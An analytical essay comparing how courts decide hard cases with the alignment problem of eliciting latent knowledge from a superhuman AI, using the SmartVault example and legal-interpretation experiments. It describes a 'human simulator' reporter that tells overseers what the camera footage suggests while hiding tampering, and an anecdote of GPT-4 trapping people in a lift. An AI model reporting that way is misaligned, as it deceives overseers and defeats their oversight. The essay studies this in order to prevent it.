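# Judicial resolution of hard cases as a model for extending human concepts in superhuman AI world models: what carries over and what does not

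## Hard cases in court and hard questions for an AI

In law, a hard case is one that existing rules and past decisions do not clearly settle. Courts often face such cases when a judge has to decide whether a word in an old law covers something its drafters never imagined. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose that AI systems should deal with unclear rules and concepts in much the same way. The proposal is easy to picture for an AI that applies a rulebook. It is much harder to assess for an AI that predicts the world better than people can and models it with different concepts, because someone or something has to put its findings into human words before people can use them.

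### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

The legal half of the subject begins outside law, with the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In 1945 Waismann, formerly of the Vienna Circle and by then at Oxford, attacked the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. He argued that most empirical concepts have boundaries in only some directions, so nobody can ever finish verifying a statement that contains one. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) discusses his best-known illustration. Someone goes to check that there is a cat next door and finds a creature that looks, feels and purrs like one. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Neither the way speakers have used the word "cat" so far nor any further fact about the animal determines whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

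Waismann's German name for this was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) traces the English name, open texture, to a suggestion by the philosopher William Kneale. Open texture is the permanent possibility that a case will arise that a concept's definition does not settle, however carefully people define it. It differs from ordinary vagueness, which people can remove by agreement. "Tall" is vague, but they can make it more precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They cannot settle every case of "cat" this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unsettled cases will be.

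The word "mother" worked well as long as the same woman normally produced the ovum, carried the child and reared it. Once technology allowed different women to fill these roles, it was fruitless to ask which of them was the real mother. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

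Not everyone accepts that all such words are open. On a widely held view, terms like "gold" refer to natural kinds, whose boundaries don't depend on how people classify things. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. On this view, the metal either is or isn't gold already, and scientists would eventually find out which. Shapiro and Roberts stay neutral on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify for a purpose, and that a cook and a biologist can group tomatoes differently without either making a mistake. The dispute matters because a question that looks open to speakers might have an answer they haven't discovered.

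The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with it at all. Around this core is what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard cases and lack others. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, is almost certain that Hart took the example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

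Schauer also recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart in their debate. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, even the core of the rule depends on its purpose as well as on ordinary usage.

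Hart's fringe is not quite the same as Waismann's porosity. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they described different phenomena: Waismann a concept that is perfectly clear until something freakish happens, and Hart a general rule whose doubtful cases include objects as familiar as bicycles. Both matter here, but Waismann's version probably matters more, because a very capable AI's inventions might well be closer to freakish cases like his cat than to familiar objects like bicycles.

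In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid hard cases by writing better rules. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances that will come up, and their aims are not yet fixed for the cases they have failed to foresee. When they banned vehicles from the park, they chose peace and quiet at the cost of keeping out cars, buses and motorcycles. They did not choose between quiet and the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because that conflict had not occurred to them, so a judge has no intention to recover on that point. Hart thought it a mistake even to wish for a rule so detailed that it settled everything beforehand. Lawmakers who freeze the meaning of a word decide future cases without knowing what they will involve, and will exclude things they would have wanted to let in. A system that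 predicted events far better than people do could reduce the ignorance of facts, but it would not settle the aims, because people have yet to choose between quiet and play.

On Hart's account, the judge begins with the plain case, the motor car, and compares the new object with it. The toy car has wheels and a motor, but it is also small, slow and fairly quiet. The judge then asks whether the resemblance is close enough in the respects that matter, which depend on the purposes one can reasonably attribute to the rule and on much else in the legal system. Where interests conflict, as quiet and play do here, the judge has to weigh them. The result is in effect a choice, because it cannot be deduced from the words of the rule. The choice is not arbitrary, though, because the judge can defend it by pointing to the resemblances. It also makes the rule's original aim more definite and settles part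 of the meaning of "vehicle" for the purposes of this rule.

In many legal systems, a court's decision also becomes a binding precedent, which later courts must follow or distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it does so because they are similar. A court distinguishes an earlier case by finding a legally relevant difference, which narrows the rule that lawyers had drawn from that case. Courts can also widen such a rule by dropping a restriction that an earlier formulation contained. Hart insisted that, despite this freedom, the English system had produced a vast number of rules as determinate as any statute. He described plain cases as familiar ones that keep recurring in similar contexts and about which people generally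 agree, and judges start from that agreement whenever they compare cases.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The example fits any number of rules. The boy could take the rule to include using his left hand, moving slowly, or putting the hat under the seat, as his father did. He picks the right rule because he already has a fair idea of what adults care about on such occasions. Developers who train an AI on examples face the same problem, but they lack the father's assurance that the learner will attend to the aspects they meant.

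Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators work together in ways too complicated for a person to control, so an AI operates them.

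This AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good by human standards. The predictor's world model is the internal representation it uses to make predictions, and its ontology is the set of things and properties it builds that model from.

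But footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must in some way have represented the interference. The AI therefore contains information that the people watching the screen lack.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's world model to answer human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply reliable answers for the cases that matter most, so the trainers use easy ones. They let a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious, run the vault, and they ask questions only when they are sure of what happened. They hope a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer the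 hard ones honestly.

It may not, because at least two different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. One reporter, the direct translator, computes the values of the human's variables, such as where the diamond is, from the values of the predictor's variables. Another, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

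Let *z* be the state of the predictor's world model, *v*(*z*) the footage and actions it contains, *T* the translation into human variables, and *H* the inference a human would draw from what is on the screen. The direct translator answers from *T*(*z*), and the human simulator answers from *H*(*v*(*z*)). The two agree whenever the footage is accurate and the human reads it correctly, and the trainers have chosen only examples where this is true. Both reporters therefore have exactly the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data don't favour the honest one, the direct translator. If a thief later takes the stone and leaves a convincing picture of it on the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If some training labels are mistaken, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so has a lower loss than the direct translator.

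More careful labelling solves only part of the problem. Suppose the person who planned the tampering also labels the footage, and so knows things an observer would miss. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that draws the best conclusions anyone could draw from the footage within human understanding. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. Trainers could use AI assistants to extend human understanding, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a network may well learn some regularities through training more efficiently than any process resembling science could explain them to people.

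These are arguments, not experimental results, and they deliberately focus on the worst case. The claim is that nobody has shown why training would not produce the human simulator, which is weaker than predicting that it would.

### Three difficulties that look alike

The function *T* may be very hard to specify. Christiano and colleagues give a simple example. A human has a variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, which records what is at that point. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human options covers those coordinates, and sets the human variable to that option.

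This is a mild form of ontology mismatch, which occurs when an AI's world model does not contain human concepts in any readily recognisable form. It is mild because the predictor still records that the thing at the point is a diamond. If it recorded only atoms, the translator would also need to work out which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues also imagine mismatches in the other direction, such as an AI that forecasts how a society will change using principles about memes, without referring to what any individual believes. They worry most about a messy model, whose parts a human would not recognise as abstractions at all. They admit that they cannot state precisely what the translation should do in general, or even why one should expect it to exist.

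With the vault in place, it becomes possible to pull apart three difficulties that discussions of AI and human concepts easily run together.

Suppose first that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, and its owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault. The answer is clearly no. The owner understands the question but cannot see the fact that settles it. Questions like this are hidden-fact questions.

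A translation problem, by contrast, comes from how the machine represents the world, and it can arise even when the question is easy. The diamond may be sitting untouched in plain view, so its owner already knows the answer. But the predictor has no "diamond" variable, so a reporter needs a function that maps the predictor's variables to the human word.

Suppose that a machine took the diamond apart overnight and rebuilt it, atom by atom, on the same pedestal. Is the original diamond still in the vault? The owner may know every detail of what happened and still be unable to answer, because nobody has yet needed to use the words "the same diamond" in such circumstances. The question is indeterminate, meaning that the human concept, as people have used it so far, gives no single right answer. Christiano and colleagues draw a similar line between quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, which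 is a central example of undetectable robbery, and replacing its atoms one at a time over many years, which is not. They set border cases aside and limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which is ELK for questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening.

A rough way to separate hidden facts from indeterminacy is to tell people everything relevant, in terms they can follow. If their doubts disappear, a fact had been hidden from them. If they go on arguing about the word, the question is probably indeterminate. The test is only rough because those who think that nature fixes the boundaries of "gold" will reply that well-informed people can go on arguing because the science is incomplete. Waismann is not much help here. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, an article on the origins of his idea, contains the criticism that he did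 not satisfactorily distinguish points about meaning from points about knowledge. His cat example supports the criticism, since it raises both whether anyone can be certain that there is a cat next door and whether "cat" applies to an animal that returns from the dead.

Indeterminate questions also tend to come with related questions about hidden facts, which do have answers. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, someone replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. It may be unclear whether the result is the same chair, but it would still be wrong to tell the person who had been sitting on it that the chair had stood there all along and nothing had happened to it. Similarly, an AI might reasonably have no answer about whether the rebuilt diamond is the same diamond, but there is a clear answer about whether a machine took it apart overnight, and the owner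 would want to know.

Courts are chiefly an example of how to answer indeterminate questions. They also deal with hidden facts, through witnesses and evidence, but in Hart's account of hard cases the judge already knows all the facts about the toy car. The judge also has little trouble with translation, because judges, lawmakers and visitors to the park share a language and agree that a motor car is a vehicle.

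An AI could face all three difficulties at once, and its answer may not show which of them produced it. For example, the reply "Yes, the diamond is in the vault", given about the rebuilt stone, might be a defensible ruling on a hard case. It might also come from a faulty translation that counts any lump of carbon on the pedestal as the diamond, or from a human simulator that computes what the footage would lead the owner to believe.

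A judge applying Hart's rule against vehicles in the park works under favourable conditions. People agree about the plain cases, a higher court can often reverse the decision, the legislature can change the rule, and there is usually time to hear the arguments before the next new kind of case arises. How much of the courts' method still works when the decision-maker does not share the lawmakers' concepts, its decisions cannot be appealed, and new, high-stakes cases arrive in quick succession?

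## The case for using courts as the model

An AI will fill gaps in its instructions somehow, even if nobody has chosen the method. Its developers can leave the method to whatever the system learned in training, or they can borrow a procedure from the courts, where judges have long used it in public and lawyers have long criticised it.

### Judges and models

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and AI models face the same task. Jurisprudence is the study of how judges should decide cases, and alignment is the work of making AI models act on human requests and values. In Caputo's simplified picture, a judge with a new case looks up the rules and then the precedents, works out the pattern behind them, and extends it to the new facts. A language model does something similar with its training data, which Caputo compares to precedent. During pretraining, the first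 phase of training, it learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, and it later extends them to new prompts.

Past decisions, like a model's earlier training, often allow a concept to be extended in more than one way. Judges then consider matters such as justice and policy, while developers use fine-tuning, a later phase of training that pushes the model towards outputs that fit chosen values. Neither lawmakers nor developers can write everything down beforehand. Hart gave two reasons for this in law, ignorance of future facts and unsettled aims, and Caputo applies both to developers as well.

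Courts and AI systems are more alike in the problem they face than in how they work. A higher court can overturn a judge who ignores a binding precedent, whereas a training example only slightly adjusts a model's parameters. Caputo's main claim still holds because it is about the shared problem, which legal theorists have worked on for generations and AI developers have only recently run into.

Caputo's chief example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. Anthropic's researchers once tried replacing the detailed list with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human feedback. But it had to work out what "good for humanity" meant from its training text, and nobody could predict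 how it would interpret the phrase in an unfamiliar case. Caputo looks to two legal theorists for something more definite.

### Fit, justification and analogy

The first is the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *Law's Empire* appeared in 1986. On Caputo's account of the book, a judge lists possible readings of the past decisions and then applies two tests. In the first, fit, the judge rejects any reading that fails to match most of the important precedents or states no principle of justice. The remaining readings must also fit the wider body of law. In the second, justification, the judge picks the reading that shows the legal record in its best moral light, considering both justice in the abstract and the community's own political views.

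Suppose that courts applying Hart's rule against vehicles in the park have already kept out vans and motorcycles and let in prams and wheelbarrows, and that a child now arrives with an electric toy car. If "vehicle" meant anything with wheels, the courts would have had to keep out the prams, so that reading fails on fit. "Vans, motorcycles and toys" matches every decision so far, but no principle explains why those things belong together, so Dworkin's judge would reject it too. Two serious candidates remain. "Vehicle" could mean anything with a motor, or anything heavy or fast enough to endanger or disturb people. Both fit the past decisions, but only the first would keep out the toy car. The judge has to decide which makes better sense of having the rule. If the rule exists to keep the park safe and quiet, the second reading is better and the child can drive in.

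The order of the tests appeals to people worried about powerful AI because values come in only after the record has removed most of the options. The more options the record removes, the less damage a decision-maker with odd values can do. Dworkin admitted that each judge ends up with an individual working conception of law and weighs its parts partly by feel. To address this problem in AI, Caputo proposes ranking the principles in a model's constitution, to establish which should take priority, and attaching decided examples to them. Members of the public would help decide these examples, including awkward ones in which two principles conflict.

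Caputo maps Dworkin's fit onto pretraining and justification onto fine-tuning, but warns that the mapping is stylised. One important difference is that Dworkin's judge rejects unprincipled patterns even if they match the record, while a model in pretraining learns whatever patterns its text contains, including prejudices.

The second theorist, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distrusts general principles. He thinks lawyers do better to reason by analogy from particular cases, using principles no broader than the case requires. People who disagree about fundamental values can then still agree on an outcome, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Some AI researchers have started building libraries of pre-decided cases on this basis. But everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so analogy requires a separate standard of relevance. Sunstein came to accept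 this, and Caputo concludes that the two approaches depend on each other, because a model needs the examples to interpret a principle and the principle to identify which features of the examples count.

### Incomplete instructions

Another argument for the legal model comes from economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to a contract between an employer and a worker. The reward function differs from what people value, much as a contract differs from what the parties want from each other. Contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every contingency.

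Yet people manage to work under incomplete contracts. A contract to paint a house might have no clause about where to pour the leftover paint, but a decorator doesn't pour it into the neighbour's pond, because the decorator knows what customers take for granted and roughly how a court would rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI able to replicate how people connect a contract to the external structure that supports it.

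If this argument is right, hard cases will arise even when the drafting is good, and a longer list of instructions will not eliminate them. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" is incomplete in the same way, because the diamond's owner has never said what should count as the same diamond. A good reporter would have to know where to look for the missing terms. The argument also sets a demanding standard, because outside institutions fill many of the gaps in human contracts. An AI that copied a judge's style of reasoning, with no court or custom behind it, would have only part of what makes contracts work.

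### An experiment with the canons

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether legal methods of interpretation make AI judgements more consistent. To illustrate the problem, they put the language model GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them and was still holding them sixteen hours into the story, when one of them was in tears. The First Law doesn't settle whether keeping them in the lift prevents harm or causes it.

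To measure how much room a rule leaves for such differences, He and colleagues showed several interpreters the same rule and the same conversation between a person and an AI, and asked each whether the AI's response complied with the rule. If *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who returned the verdict *y*, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

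The result is 0 when everyone agrees. With five interpreters who must answer yes or no, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

The interpreters were five open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The 56 rules were lightly reworded from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude, and the conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Without any guidance on interpretation, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. For a rule requiring responses to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one dissented in 94% of conversations.

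He and colleagues then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and ran them on 5,000 conversations, first with no guidance and then under each of twelve interpretive constraints, which they wrote into the models' instructions. Two of the constraints reflect the main schools of statutory interpretation: one keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the other reads them in the light of their purpose. The other ten come from canons, the maxims that judges use to read statutes. The canon of negative implication, for instance, treats a list as complete, so that whatever the drafters left out, they meant to leave out. The surplusage canon assumes that every word adds something to the meaning. These are the average levels of disagreement that He and colleagues found:

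| Rule (shortened) | No constraint | Lowest with a constraint | Highest with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (ordinary meaning only) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplusage) | 0.71 (three canons tie) |
| Be flexible and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (add nothing to the text) |
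| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (purpose, and harmonious reading) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonious reading) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

For each rule, the most helpful constraint reduced disagreement by between a quarter and a third. These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the best of twelve constraints was chosen after the results were known. No constraint was best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with two of the rules and least with another, and a few constraints slightly increased disagreement compared with no guidance. Constraints could also create disagreement in conversations on which the models had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the surplusage canon removed more disagreement than it created in this way.

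In a second experiment, He and colleagues rewrote five rules, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. A single model applied each rule under all twelve constraints to stand in for twelve interpreters, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. "Minimise overall threats to humanity" became an instruction to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity, and disagreement fell from 0.41 to 0.03. Seven people checked whether the new wordings preserved the rules' meaning, and most accepted this one.

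Other rewrites went badly wrong. One procedure turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response contain an original song or rhyme that promotes safe behaviour. The new rule is easy to apply consistently, because almost anyone can tell whether a response contains a song, but it no longer serves the old rule's purpose. Entropy is low whenever interpreters agree, whatever they agree on, and He and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee the reading the rule-maker intended. In the SmartVault, a panel of five human simulators would score a perfect 0 while agreeing that a fake diamond was real. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that telling models how to read a rule can make their readings more predictable.

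### Legal alignment and the developers' documents

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) combines this work with related proposals in a research programme called legal alignment. It proposes that AI systems obey the law, and that the relationship between an AI and its user borrow legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. It also proposes teaching AI systems to interpret unclear instructions as lawyers do, which is the part relevant to hard cases.

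Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI whose standing instructions include the words "respect privacy". A user asks it to work out from public information who is behind some anonymous social media accounts. The information is public, but the people chose to be anonymous, and the instruction doesn't specify which matters more. A legally aligned system would consider how similar requests had been decided and the instruction's purpose. They suggest that institutions could also require the system to justify its interpretation.

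That last suggestion may be the programme's best argument where an AI knows more than the people in charge of it. Judges already review the decisions of specialist agencies and trustees without sharing all of their knowledge, partly by demanding reasons. An overseer who can't check a decision directly may still notice that the reasons ignore the evidence or contradict an earlier ruling. Kolt and colleagues hope that a similar duty to give reasons could constrain AI systems that humans don't fully understand. They also acknowledge that current techniques for explaining a model's outputs are often unreliable. Their hope depends on those techniques, because even well-argued reasons are of little use if they are unrelated to why the model answered as it did.

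They treat law as a lower bound, necessary for safe AI but not sufficient. They are tentatively optimistic that the approach would work for superintelligence. They point out that law has kept some control over increasingly complex bodies such as multinational corporations, and that AI could itself get better at applying legal methods. The corporate example is only partly encouraging, since even a complicated multinational is still made up of people.

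AI companies already publish documents that need interpretation. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but gave little guidance on what to do when its values conflicted. The 2026 revision dropped the legal texts and tries to give that guidance. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, settled conflicts through a "chain of command" that ranks instructions. Kolt and colleagues criticize it for explaining principles such as "uphold fairness" with only a handful of short scenarios.

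Kolt and colleagues note that such documents are growing longer and more complex. Even a long one, however, leaves much to its reader's judgment. Courts also leave much to judges, but they add published opinions and appeals, which no document can provide by itself.

### From the park to the vault

None of these authors proposes a way to translate an unfamiliar world model into human concepts. They write about rules and values for models trained on human language, which includes millions of sentences using words like "vehicle" and "privacy". The SmartVault's predictor has learned from camera footage and may have no concept of a diamond. Extending the courts' method to eliciting latent knowledge therefore goes beyond what these authors propose, but a supporter could build a good version from Dworkin's two tests.

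Suppose the developers have several candidate translations, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. Each takes a state *z* of the predictor's world model and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developers also have settled cases, states of the vault for which people already know the answer. These cases act as precedents. The developers discard every candidate that gets too many of them wrong, and rank the rest by how well each serves the purpose of the question.

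Three candidates might survive the first test:

- *T*₁ answers "yes" if the object on the pedestal has the structure, cut and flaws of the stone that the owner deposited.
- *T*₂ answers "yes" only if the object is also made of the same matter, with an unbroken history.
- *T*₃ answers "yes" if a person watching the footage would conclude that the diamond was there.

*T*₃, the human simulator, passes because it agrees with the others on every case that people could settle, which is also why it passed training.

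Dworkin's method has two advantages over ordinary training here. First, it gives the human simulator, *T*₃, no credit for repeating people's labelling mistakes, which training rewards. Fit, in Dworkin's theory, is only a rough threshold, so a candidate that passes gains nothing by matching the record more closely. Second, purpose counts heavily against *T*₃. The owner asks because she wants to know about the stone, and if she only wanted to know what the footage suggested, she could watch it herself. Her reason for asking therefore separates the direct translator from the human simulator, which the settled cases could not do.

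The method can also help with questions that Christiano and colleagues set aside. For the diamond that a machine rebuilt overnight, the answer is "yes" under *T*₁ and "no" under *T*₂, and both fit everything people have said about diamonds. A jeweller who wants to sell the stone for its looks has reason to prefer *T*₁, while a museum that displays it because a queen once wore it would probably prefer *T*₂. The reporter could give the answer that suits the person asking, explain why, and mention what happened overnight, so that anyone who disagreed with the ruling would still have the facts. If people accepted the ruling, it would become one of the settled cases.

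All of this assumes that someone knows what each candidate translation computes. In court, the rival readings of "vehicle" are stated in plain English, and a judge can ask what purpose each would serve. Candidate translations inside a neural network would be long lists of numbers, with no labels showing which tracks the stone and which tracks the screen. The developers could ask a second AI to describe them, but then they would have to trust its descriptions. They could also test the candidates on staged thefts, but people can stage only the thefts they can think of, and the owner most needs to know about the ones they can't.

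## The case that courts rely on conditions a superhuman AI would lack

Readings stated in plain English are not the only advantage that a judge has over an AI's developers. An opponent of the legal model can turn the other advantages into an argument with five premises:

1. Judges extend old words successfully because they share most of their concepts with the lawmakers and with the people who live under the law.
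2. When a judge extends a word badly, other people can notice the mistake and correct it.
3. New kinds of case arrive slowly enough, and one bad ruling usually does little enough harm, for the correction to come in time.
4. An AI that translates a superhuman world model into human words may have none of these advantages.
5. If a method has worked only under certain conditions, its record is no evidence that it will work without them.

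If all five are true, the courts' success gives no reason to expect an AI to succeed by copying them.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. The first three explain why existing courts work, and legal historians could test them, perhaps by studying courts that colonial powers set up among people whose concepts the colonizers did not share. Premise 4 forecasts only that an AI may lack the three advantages, so the conclusion can't be more certain than that.

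Premise 5, a principle about evidence, is too strong. A good record under easy conditions is weak evidence about performance under hard ones, but it is still evidence. Some parts of the courts' method also may not depend on the conditions. The opponent can still make the milder claim, which seems fair, that supporters of the legal model have to show which parts those are.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about shared concepts, because courts also need shared concepts to correct mistakes. An appeal court can reverse a bad ruling about a toy car only because its judges know what a toy car is.

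### How far apart two ontologies could be

A judge deciding whether an electric scooter is allowed in Hart's park may never have seen one before, but has words for its wheels, motor, rider and speed. Of the words needed to describe the case, only "vehicle" is in doubt.

Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of ontology mismatch, none of which would leave an AI as well placed as a judge. In one, which involves physics, the AI's model might contain only atoms and empty space. A judge in that position would receive a list of all the atoms in the park and would have to work out whether any of them made up a scooter or a child.

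This kind is the easiest to picture, but Christiano and colleagues think it is unlikely, and that it would be one of the easier kinds to deal with. Scientists are good at working out how newly discovered structures make up familiar ones, as they did when they explained heat by the motion of molecules, and training might find the right translation fairly easily.

Another kind of AI forecasts social change from principles about memes. Suppose a town council asks it whether the residents want the park closed. Nothing in its model represents any resident's wishes, yet it might predict very accurately what each of them would tell a pollster. A reporter that passed on those predictions as its answer would be a human simulator, but it would sound exactly like a reporter that had translated the social patterns into facts about what people want.

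Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which rules of thumb about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or the model might reason from a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels. They point to large language models, in which researchers in 2021 could recognise some computations but could not recognise many others. They also consider it plausible that such models think mostly in human concepts, and say nobody knows enough to be confident either way.

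The distance between ontologies also affects which reporter training produces. Penalising complexity might help developers avoid the human simulator, but it can have the opposite effect when the ontologies are far apart. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only to record where each human concept appears in the predictor's world model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that has to count the people in a room. The translation is short if the predictor represents solid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, longer again with atoms, and longer still with fields. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model, so beyond some point it is the simpler reporter and the penalty favours it.

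They admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but other mismatches could have the same effect. Nothing similar happens in court, where the legal meaning of "vehicle" doesn't get longer each time engineers learn more about motors.

All three mismatches are imagined cases, so they show only how different an AI's situation could be from a judge's.

### Extending a concept one case at a time

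A supporter of precedent would naturally reply that courts get from the motor car to the strangest invention in small steps. They decide the next case, which resembles the last one, and that decision becomes a starting point for the case after it. On this view, an AI could do the same and never need to make a large leap.

An argument from the debate over ELK follows this idea to its end in order to show that something must be wrong with it. Take the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" and let *C* be the set of cases in which it has a true answer. Within *C* is a smaller set *E*₀ of easy cases, which people can label without error. Now suppose that developers have an automatic method which, given labels for the easy cases, always produces a reporter with two guarantees:

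- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- Generalisation: the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Neither guarantee is much use alone, because a reporter with no safety guarantee could answer at random, and one that never had to generalise could memorise the labels and answer "no" to everything else.

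Let *B*₀ be the easy cases in which the answer is "yes", and *B*₁ the cases in which the new reporter answers "yes". Neither set contains a mistake, so the combined set *B*₀ ∪ *B*₁ doesn't either, and it is larger than *B*₀ because the reporter generalised. The developers can therefore add the new cases to their training set, much as a court adds a precedent, and run the method again to get a third set, *B*₂, which they add in the same way. Provided they can always train a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process can stop only when no "yes" cases are left. By then the combined reporters are right about every case in *C*.

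So a small set of labelled vault videos would yield the correct use of "the diamond is in the vault" in every situation, including those that involve undiscovered physics. People who make this argument don't believe this is possible, and they conclude that no automatic method could offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases. They challenge anyone who disagrees to say where the extra information came from.

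The argument is not a proof. One gap is that a reporter could satisfy the generalisation guarantee forever without approaching any interesting case. Similarly, a court could rule every year that a car with one more sticker is still a vehicle. Each ruling would be correct and new, but the court would never decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. A stronger guarantee would close the gap. If each round settled a tenth of the remaining cases, fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds. But it is less plausible that any method could meet this guarantee, so finding that none can would be less surprising.

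### The dog and the diamond

On this argument, the missing information is about values. Part of ELK's appeal is that it seems to avoid having to teach an AI what people value. The AI only has to report the facts about a plan, and people then use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. Its trainers can therefore ask only factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and never ask whether a plan is good.

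People change their concepts when they meet something strange enough, and how they change them depends on what they want. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event divide the pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Whether a pilot holds a licence is a matter of fact, and so far the licensed pilots have also been the experienced ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The organisers can count her as licensed, count her as unlicensed or create a third group, and none of these choices gets a fact wrong. Their choice will depend on whether they keep the list to comply with the law or to prevent accidents, and a record of who held a licence does not contain that information. An AI could therefore learn their present concept perfectly and still be unable to predict how they would apply it to a case like hers.

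A stranger example shows why this could be dangerous. An AI is planning surgery on a pet dog, and one of its plans would rebuild the dog as its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Afterwards the dog is healthy by every familiar test. Its heart beats, its blood tests look normal and it is pleased to see its owner. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog's body now works with the opposite forms from those in its food. It can't live on anything that grows on Earth, so it starves. If the people who labelled the training cases had never heard of handed molecules, they would be baffled, and even a post-mortem would show them apparently normal organs.

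Now suppose that the AI turns the diamond in the vault into its mirror image. Nobody minds, because the diamond is as hard and as bright as before, and its owner would say without hesitation that it was still there.

The AI should still apply "in the vault" to a diamond that has been mirrored, but it should not still apply "healthy" to a mirrored dog. It also has to know that moving or turning either of them is harmless, although its training set can't have included every position. According to the argument, the cases differ because mirroring preserves everything people value in a diamond but destroys something they value in a dog. An AI can therefore extend human concepts safely only if it knows a good deal about human values, even when the concepts seem to have nothing to do with values.

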